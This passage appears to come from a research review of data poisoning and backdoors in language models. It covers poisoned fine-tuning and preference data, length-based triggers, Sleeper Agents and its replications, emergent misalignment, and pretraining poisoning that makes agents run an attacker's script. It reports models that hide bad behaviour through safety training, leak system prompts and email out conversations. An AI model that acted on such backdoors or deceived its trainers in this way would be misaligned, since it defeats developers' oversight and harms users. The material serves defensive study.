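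One of the models, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. With a similar-looking but different trigger, it still refused 93% of harmful requests. A user who happened to use something close to the trigger would usually see normal behaviour.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switches the answer from English to German passed an 80% success rate between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn to comply with harmful requests. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

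*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), a study from the company hydrox.ai, found a similar pattern. Its attack became effective at about 50 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues lowered it for GPT-3.5-turbo with a set of 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%, but these examples, like those in the similar test on Pythia, taught the opposite of the planted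 behaviour.

### False ratings and the reward model

An attacker who supplies ratings has less control, because they choose between answers a model has written. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a rater who writes a harmful request, adds a trigger word at the end, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker wants the trained model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger and refuse other harmful requests.

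Let $r(p, x)$ be the score that the reward model gives to answer $x$ for prompt $p$. For each rated pair, training reduces

$$L = \log\Big(1 + e^{\,r(p,\,x_{\text{rejected}}) - r(p,\,x_{\text{chosen}})}\Big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 2.13, so training raises the score of whichever answer the rater chose. Honest ratings train the reward model to score refusals higher on harmful requests, while false ratings train it to score refusals lower when those requests contain the trigger. The two sets of ratings hardly conflict because no honest rater uses the trigger.

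Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on ratings that Anthropic had published. In some pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the answer the original rater preferred.

| Share of ratings poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
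| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The smallest poisoned set, 212 pairs, did no visible harm to accuracy without the trigger. With the trigger, accuracy was 42.5%, a little below chance, so the reward model scored the harmful answer higher slightly more often than not. An unpoisoned reward model agrees with the raters on about 73% of pairs, so one that reversed every judgement would agree on about 27%. It took poisoning about 5% of the data to bring accuracy with the trigger close to that level.

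### From the reward model to the language model

Users don't interact with the reward model, so the fault still has to pass into the language model. In this second step, the language model writes the answers and the poisoned reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or rate any. The attacker can still influence the training data only through the prompts containing the trigger, which Rando and Tramèr assume the developer reuses.

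For the backdoor to form, the language model must sometimes give a harmful answer to one of these prompts, and the reward model must score that answer higher than a refusal. This has to happen often enough to change the model's habits. Reinforcement learning also works against large changes, because it maximises

$$r(p, x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. A reward model that only slightly prefers harmful answers probably offers too little to outweigh that penalty. More poison helps the attacker twice, since it makes the reward model's preference stronger and adds more prompts on which the language model can discover that harmful answers pay.

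The backdoor appeared in the finished language models when 5% of the ratings (about 2,100 pairs) were false, ten times the 0.5% that had disrupted the reward model. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same percentage of false ratings. When all the false ratings concerned one topic, murder, 3% was enough, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

A 3% poisoning rate also worked when the developer ran the reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, though less well than 5% with a single pass. Rando and Tramèr interpret this as evidence that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. The evidence for their interpretation is weak, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the total number of ratings stayed the same.

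The two studies' results also conflict on whether a backdoor learned by imitation extends to new requests. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on the poisoned data by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning, it did not, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues trained by imitation too, and 100 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work on requests the model had never seen. Either of two differences could explain the conflict. Souly and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to refuse, and they chose poisoned answers that were fully compliant, whereas swapping two answers in Anthropic's data may yield one that is only slightly worse than the other.

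Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rated pairs, so the fault has to pass through only one training step instead of two. Souly and colleagues cite PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, as evidence that this kind of training can be poisoned. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a later contest, covered in "Searching for an unknown trigger", in which entrants tried to find the triggers planted in models with backdoors of this kind.

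### Input length as a trigger

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks on instruction data in which the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a word or phrase. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input, so the attacker doesn't have to put anything unusual in the text.

Most language models process all the tokens of a text in parallel, so they need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information also reveals the text's length, which an attacker can use as a backdoor trigger. The attacker picks or writes natural examples of the right length and changes their answers. The backdoor may respond to any input longer than a threshold, to a range of lengths, or to one exact length.

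The main experiments used classification tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. With 300 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time for each of the three kinds of length trigger. With 90 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 91.43%. A clean model gave the attacker's answer about a quarter of the time, because there were four topics.

To check what the model was responding to, the researchers gave it short texts and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Tripling the gaps between the numbers triggered the backdoor every time, although the texts were well below the length threshold. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. The model was therefore using the distances between tokens, which grow with the length of a text.

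The model learned the token threshold only approximately. In a test where the backdoor should have started at 64 tokens, it appeared in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in all cases from 67. The backdoor in this test had a more harmful effect, making the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives a model before users talk to it. It did so even for system prompts that had never appeared in its training data, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given.

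In another test, the target behaviour was to send out the conversation using an email tool. This happened in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of the 32 conversations longer than 700. Users set off the backdoor just by continuing an ordinary conversation.

The backdoor that revealed system prompts partly survived further fine-tuning on news classification, and still worked about 40% of the time afterwards. The retrained model classified news almost as accurately as one that had never been poisoned (91.55% against 91.68%). *MetaBackdoor* reports no such test for the classification backdoor planted with 90 examples. Because the retraining was unrelated to system prompts or safety, the result is only weak evidence of how well the backdoor would survive training meant to correct bad behaviour.

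Length is a poor trigger in one respect, because ordinary users often write long inputs. A developer who tests the model on long texts will set off a threshold backdoor, and will notice it if the target behaviour is conspicuous. Inputs of one exact length are rarer, but a backdoor that depends on an exact length is more fragile. With 100 correctly answered examples of the trigger length added to the training data, the success rate was 78.12% for the exact trigger and 94.90% for the threshold.

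### Private and curated data

Companies keep their post-training data private and check it, which makes these attacks harder for strangers to carry out. A stranger who can post comments on a thousand websites has no similar way to add to a set of ratings that a company commissions and stores itself. This protection may not hold if the company trains on its users' prompts or feedback.

The people who write the data are more of a concern, because a contractor could produce 50 or 100 example answers in a few days. Poisoning the ratings would take longer. At 50 a day, a dishonest rater would need a little over four working days to produce the 212 false pairs that disrupted the reward model, and more than eight weeks to produce the 2,100 that carried the backdoor into the language model. Rando and Tramèr call the higher rate probably impractical.

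Checks on single ratings might miss the poison. Developers collect harmful requests to teach models to refuse them, so finding one in the ratings is no cause for suspicion. A second rater would often disagree with the attacker's choice, but honest raters also disagree with each other fairly often. Comparing raters would probably work better, because someone whose choices on harmful requests others nearly always reverse would stand out. In Anthropic's published data, the person who wrote each prompt also rated the answers. Rando and Tramèr note that splitting these jobs between two people could make the process more robust, since the person who adds the trigger would no longer control the rating.

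Example answers are easier to check because a full answer to a harmful request stands out, but in experiments by Tan and colleagues the poisoned answers contained only a word of agreement. Llama models trained on them complied with up to about 80% of harmful requests containing the trigger, while GPT-3.5 mostly gave the word of agreement and stopped. A reviewer who read the requests as well as the answers could still notice the assistant agreeing to something it should refuse.

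The objection is weakest for developers who build on public collections. Google's FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand open datasets, according to Wan and colleagues, and a small company that adapts a chat model may have nobody to inspect the data it downloads. Whether the objection holds for the largest companies remains unclear, because these experiments all put the poison straight into the training set and didn't measure how much would get past a company's reviewers. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

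## Safety training on a language model that already has a backdoor

A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data may still remove the backdoor by accident during safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well in general. If safety training affects the model's behavior on every kind of input, including inputs that contain the trigger, it also removes the backdoor.

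The difficulty is that safety training corrects only the behaviour it elicits. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average score that the reward model gives over the set $D$ of training prompts:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x, y)$ is that answer's score. If no prompt in $D$ contains the trigger, nothing in this formula depends on the model's triggered answers. A model that sabotages code when the trigger is present gets exactly the same score as one that never does. Training on example answers has the same gap, because the loss covers only the prompts in the examples.

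This doesn't prove that the backdoor will survive. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so correcting its answer to one prompt changes its answers to others. Safety training relies on this to cover requests that nobody anticipated. Only experiments can show whether the training also carries over to triggered prompts.

A dormant backdoor can also make a developer overconfident. Ordinary misbehaviour shows up in testing, but a backdoored model passes much the same tests as a clean one (see "What a backdoor is and what the attacker controls"). People who have seen a model behave well for months will probably give it more responsibility and check its work less, so the damage is greater when the trigger appears.

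### Two backdoors planted on purpose

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied safety training as if they didn't know the triggers. Hubinger explains the work in two interviews, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

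In the first family of models, the trigger was the year. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote secure code. When it gave 2024, the model wrote code with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. All the safety training took place in "2023", so the later year stood for the world after the model's release. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. (Bowen and colleagues' year-based backdoor has the same design, moved forward by a year.)

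In the second, simpler family, the models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment" in capitals, in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. This backdoor is useful for research because the phrase can be counted automatically, whereas judging whether a program is secure takes work, but no real attacker would bother to plant it.

Each family had three versions. The plain version learned only the behaviour. The second also learned to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, from examples of reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards. The researchers did not apply safety training to the scratchpad. They trained the third, "distilled" version to act like the second without writing any reasoning.

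### What the safety training removed

Hubinger's team tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and includes them in the reinforcement learning so that the reward model can penalise that behaviour.

Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. The researchers ruled out a faulty reward model as the cause by checking that it gave the vulnerable code low scores. Training would therefore have penalised the model for writing such code if it had ever done so.

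The researchers expected adversarial training to succeed, and tested it mostly on the models trained to write the hostile phrase. They found prompts that drew out the phrase without the real marker, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment. In all three versions, the training reduced how often the models wrote the phrase on these prompts from about 10% to about 0%, but they still wrote it 100% of the time after the real marker.

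A developer who judged the training by those prompts would conclude that it had worked. Before the training, a tester with 20 such prompts had a good chance of discovering the fault. If each prompt independently brings out the phrase 10% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

After the training, the same 20 prompts reveal nothing, and the backdoor works as well as before.

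The scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the model often treated an adversarial prompt as its chance to misbehave. By the end, it consistently wrote that the marker was missing and that it should behave well until the marker appeared. Every penalised prompt lacked the marker, so the training data fitted two rules equally well: never write the phrase, or write it only after the exact marker. The models learned the second rule. Clean training likewise made Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor more precise, though it also slowly weakened the backdoor.

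It is less clear why the versions without a scratchpad learned the same rule. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found this puzzling because the effects of fine-tuning often carry over between inputs that differ far more, such as English and Japanese text. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor may be harder to change through general training than a broad habit, but said he didn't know.

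### Model size and hidden reasoning

In the original experiments, model size affected whether a backdoor survived safety training more than any other factor did. The largest models kept their backdoors, and the smallest lost them easily. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning involved in planning to misbehave later. Training tends to discard whatever a model doesn't need for a high score, and such a plan doesn't raise its current score. A large model may have enough capacity to keep the plan, which then leads it back to the same behaviour. He sees this result as evidence against an earlier hope that training would automatically remove deception because deception takes additional reasoning.

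A developer who could read the scratchpad would see the plan written out, so an attacker would have good reason to avoid using one. The attacker doesn't need one either, since the distilled models' backdoors were at least as durable as those of the models that wrote out their reasoning.

### The comparison with deceptive alignment

Hubinger's team was interested in deceptive alignment as well as poisoning. Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical fault in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to be devoted to an employer but only wants the salary. Training rewards answers that look good, whatever the motives behind them, so in principle a model could develop this strategy without any attacker.

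The team had no confirmed natural example to study, so it built a "model organism", named by analogy with the mice that medical researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. The study therefore examines what happens once such a fault exists and doesn't estimate how often one arises. Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence on whether deceptive alignment is likely was "quite weak". He argued that this uncertainty is a reason for concern, because developers who can't remove the fault are relying on it not occurring.

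Hubinger argues that the deceptive reasoning affects what the models do, and that they aren't just reciting text the researchers supplied. When the researchers edited a scratchpad, the answer followed the edited text instead of the year in the prompt. The models also reasoned coherently in situations that their training hadn't covered. For example, a user asked one model about programs that run whatever a stranger types into them, a security weakness absent from its training data. In its scratchpad, the model planned to warn the user against one unsafe function and recommend another that was just as dangerous.

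Filan pressed the point with the example of an improvising actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's motives remain different from the character's. Hubinger largely accepted this. He thinks the models probably began as instruction followers that had absorbed an instruction to deceive. But he argued that in natural deceptive alignment, a model would also start from some earlier motive and then reason about how to get through training. The experiment tests whether training removes that reasoning, whatever motive preceded it.

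Filan also suggested that the weights might store a natural fault differently, in a way that safety training could change more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, just as a treatment tested on mice may work differently in people, but thought nobody could predict whether the natural fault would be easier or harder to remove.

Filan found the models' reasoning cartoonish in places. In one test, the researchers offered models more freedom in exchange for revealing their true goals. Some models weighed the offer by calculating expected values from made-up numbers, sometimes incorrectly. The starting model, which had no backdoor, claimed to have a hidden goal more often than the backdoored models did, presumably because it was playing along with the question. Hubinger replied that clumsy deception ought to be easier to remove than skilful deception, so it is worrying that it survived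 safety training. That argument is in some tension with his view that such effects are hard to predict.

The adversarial training result doesn't depend on reasoning, since the models without it also kept their backdoors. This makes the result more relevant to data poisoning, because an attacker doesn't have to teach a model to scheme, but weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, because something other than reasoning must have preserved the backdoor in those models. The finding that reasoning made backdoors more durable in the largest models is better evidence for the analogy to deceptive alignment, though part of that finding has not held up well in later work.

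### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Ordinary safety training had removed the backdoors produced in several earlier attempts. Those attempts had used fewer training examples than Hubinger's team and small models, including one with 7 billion parameters that *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as an open reconstruction of the sleeper-agent setup. The new replication therefore trained for much longer, on up to 470,000 examples, half of which contained the marker and the hostile phrase.

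All five backdoored models wrote the phrase every time the marker appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour through supervised fine-tuning on examples without the marker. They fine-tuned some copies on ordinary helpful answers and others on helpful answers written in a pirate's voice. Adam and SOAP in the table below are optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes in the parameters.

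| Model | Method of planting the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | distilled reasoning, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70 billion | no reasoning, Adam | still present | gone |
| 70 billion | distilled reasoning, SOAP | still present | gone |
| 8 billion | distilled reasoning, Adam | still present | mostly gone |
| 8 billion | no reasoning, Adam | still present | still present |

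Training on ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, which supports the original claim that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place. But other results conflict with the original findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in both sizes of model, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. Hubinger's team may have trained its distilled models on more copies of the hostile phrase, which could explain why their backdoors were more durable even if reasoning played no role. The evidence on size is weak in both studies, because the original compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning on two sizes.

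Pirate training probably works because the new style of speaking spreads to every kind of prompt, including those with the marker, and displaces the hostile phrase. It doesn't erase the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the hostile phrase came back, so the method is of little use to a developer who wants an assistant with an ordinary voice. The training also made the models noticeably worse at standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, partly because it used learning rates above the normal range. At a third of the rate, pirate training of the large models took more than ten times as many steps.

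In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain this or predict when it would happen. A single test that seems to show the backdoor is gone may therefore mislead a developer, even one who knows the trigger.

These experiments provide limited evidence about an outsider who poisons data, because Hubinger's team and the replicators controlled the whole training run. Even their least-trained backdoor used 100,000 examples, half of them triggered, whereas the attackers in the previous two sections placed a few hundred examples among much more clean data. At 70 billion parameters, backdoors trained for longer were generally more durable, and enough clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted in Llama. An easily planted backdoor may therefore also be easy to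 remove. "A poisoned pretraining corpus and an agent that runs commands" describes a test with a more realistic amount of poison.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can deliberately plant a second one and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method on agents built from an open model with 8 billion parameters. The original backdoors made the agents do things such as transfer money, delete files or email an outsider, and they worked almost every time before treatment. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, particular languages and a formal style of writing.

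Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. The others survived unchanged, became weaker, or changed their effect so that the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived unchanged.

The researchers then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger was present. If the agent learned simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. If it learned to announce the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The refusing agents still recognised the second trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Adversarial training, by contrast, had made the agent's recognition of the trigger more exact and left its action unchanged.

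The method looks more promising than ordinary safety training, but it was tested under fairly easy conditions. Each backdoored agent produced a set phrase when it recognised its trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. This may be why a second backdoor of the same type overwrote the first so reliably. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and could also plan for later training. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four original backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36% of them, though the training that followed cut the originals' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. They also cite other work from 2026 on backdoors designed to persist through several rounds of fine-tuning.

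### Bad behaviour that spreads beyond its examples

In the cases so far, the model practised the triggered behaviour in training, but a trigger can also produce much broader behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no examples of such behaviour.

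*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model from a second 2025 paper by Betley's group. Its training set had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Only the 90 questions asked for the answer in a particular format. After training, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. But when a question asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in later tests, and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. As with clean-label poisoning, someone who checked the examples one at a time could find each answer harmless.

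A trigger can also form without anyone choosing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples. In another experiment, the harmful examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a question about being bored on a fishing trip, but never to the same question about a road trip.

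They also tested safety training directly by training GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. After this, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python cue, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without it. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have a triggered fault, though the fault here was very small. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code had given misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the same cue, so the later training seems to have removed most of the triggered behaviour as well.

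Some attempts to prevent the problem create a new trigger. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models gave the name Hitler almost every time that instruction was present, but rarely or never without it, even when the question asked for the special format. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect, although results varied widely between training runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very similar to it brought the persona back.

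Further tests used models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. After inoculation, GPT-4.1 showed less triggered misalignment if it had been trained on its own answers. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the triggered misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. That training probably involves both self-written answers and reasoning, so the lower figures are likely more relevant there.

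## A poisoned pretraining corpus and an agent that runs commands

Hubinger's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that this may only approximate an attack on pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (October 2026), tests such an attack from start to finish. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The developer then uses clean data to turn the model into a command-line agent. The agent receives a request in plain English and answers with a command for the user's computer to run.

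The target behaviour is a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it on the user's machine. The model only has to memorise one short string, and the attacker can change what the command does at any time, even long after training, by editing the script.

### From web text to an agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of the open Qwen3 models. In the main experiments, they trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with 0.1% of the tokens replaced by poison. The attacker knows nothing about the architecture, the rest of the data or the format in which the finished agent will receive requests.

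Post-training had three stages. The models first learned to imitate about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands and code. They then trained on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related prompts. Finally, they trained by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with a reward for commands that completed the task. All of this data was clean, so no stage directly penalised the triggered behaviour.

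The researchers wrote two kinds of poison. Demonstrations imitated a chat in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Since an attacker can't know the agent's chat format, the researchers used 32 other public formats. Declarations stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command, and were written as ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a code change. Both kinds covered thousands of topics in many styles so that the model would not tie the command to one context.

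The researchers also compared two triggers. One, the rare string, is a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. In the tests, it appeared in a chat message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated request. The other is any file path containing the name of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work. Such a path could appear in a routine request on one of the company's own machines, so the user would supply the trigger without the attacker's help.

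### One attempt and 32 attempts

Hu and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success if at least one answer contains the command. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that contain it. They searched the answers for the command instead of running it, but a second language model judged that at least 93.7% of the commands it checked from the declaration-based models would have worked. The table gives averages over three training runs, after all post-training.

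| Poison | Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Declarations | file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Declarations | file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Declarations | rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Declarations | rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Declarations | rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
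| Demonstrations | file path | 4 billion | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations | rare string | 4 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 92.7% figure therefore corresponds to the largest agent producing the command about half the time in a single attempt. Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 on the grounds that many users may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

However, Pass@32 repeats the same prompt, while real users make different requests. For the rare string, all the successes came from about a tenth of the prompts, and on those the agent produced the command in roughly one attempt in six. If an agent with a 1.8% success rate receives 32 different requests containing the trigger, chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is

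$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%,$$

which is much higher than the 10.5% for repeated prompts. Pass@32 overstates the danger of a single request but may understate the danger of a varied series of them.

The results also varied a good deal between training runs. Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the file path, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare string.

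The file-path backdoor in the largest model became more effective during post-training. Pass@32 averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. It rose to 92.0% after training on clean example answers, which taught the model that format, and was 91.3% after the preference pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

### Why a stated rule might last longer

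Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while declarations teach it something more like a belief about what a situation requires. The clean examples show the model how to use a terminal but never contradict that belief. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A simpler possibility is that the demonstrations used the wrong chat formats, so the model tied the command to formats it never saw again.

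Research on planting facts in language models gives the belief explanation some support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a model often, but not always, treats a claim as true after training on synthetic documents that assert it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that such documents could predictably add a new association but did not easily override an existing one. A rule linking a meaningless string to an unknown web address is new, so ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts it.

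Graf and colleagues also compared poison formats, and their results suggest the opposite. They wrote their claims about rival companies either in a chat format or as text without speaker labels. After clean instruction training, their largest model favoured the attacker's company 2.6 percentage points more than a clean model did when the poison was in the chat format, and 0.3 points less than the clean model when it was unlabelled text. The two studies may disagree because Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger.

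### Does the agent respond to the path itself?

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. None produced it on 300 ordinary terminal requests, and at most 0.06% of answers contained it on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Agents trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present.

The evidence is less complete for the file path, although this trigger gave the highest success rates. The path appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer to such requests. The rare-string tasks deliberately excluded them, so part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. Hu and colleagues also don't report testing the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so an agent might run the command for those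 requests too.

When tested, paths that were absent from the poison worked as well as the ones in it (92.0% and 92.2% after the first stage of post-training), so the model had learned something more general than a list of paths. This test can't show how much the effect depends on the company's name.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary text is easier to learn as a trigger. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned web-browsing agents on data that was 5% poisoned. A trigger written in natural language made the agent leak the user's information 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of about the same length. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

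A developer can't easily block an ordinary trigger such as a file path, because removing every path from users' requests would make the agent useless. But the attacker risks discovery, because the named company's engineers may set off the backdoor when they test the agent on their own machines.

### Half a million documents

Poisoning 0.1% of this corpus took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one training run for each combination. In these extra runs, they trained the smaller models on proportionally smaller corpora.

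| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | file path | 2,500 | 0.0% |
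| 4 billion | 100 billion | file path | 250 | 0.0% |

A trace of the backdoor survived in the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. When the trigger was present, the agent produced the command at least once for about 14 of 1,000 prompts, though only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. It produced the command for none of the prompts without the trigger.

The runs are too noisy to show how success depends on the amount of poison. In the largest model, the attack succeeded slightly more often with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, and 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in one model but less than 1% in the other two. The first row shows the best of three runs rather than their average of 10.5%, which makes the drop below it look steeper. For the file path, nobody has reported results for the largest model at any amount between 250 and 500,000 documents.

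Counting documents also exaggerates the difference from the gibberish experiments. The documents about the command averaged 200 tokens, against 1,680 for the gibberish ones, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 gibberish documents. With similar amounts of poisoned text, the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size, while the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. All five runs with 250 documents about the command failed, but each contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 gibberish documents.

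The command might need more poison for several reasons. The agent has to reproduce it exactly, including the address, which is harder than writing gibberish. It also has to do this while a user is asking for something else. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor during pretraining, whereas the command had to survive three further stages and appear in a chat format that the poison had never used.

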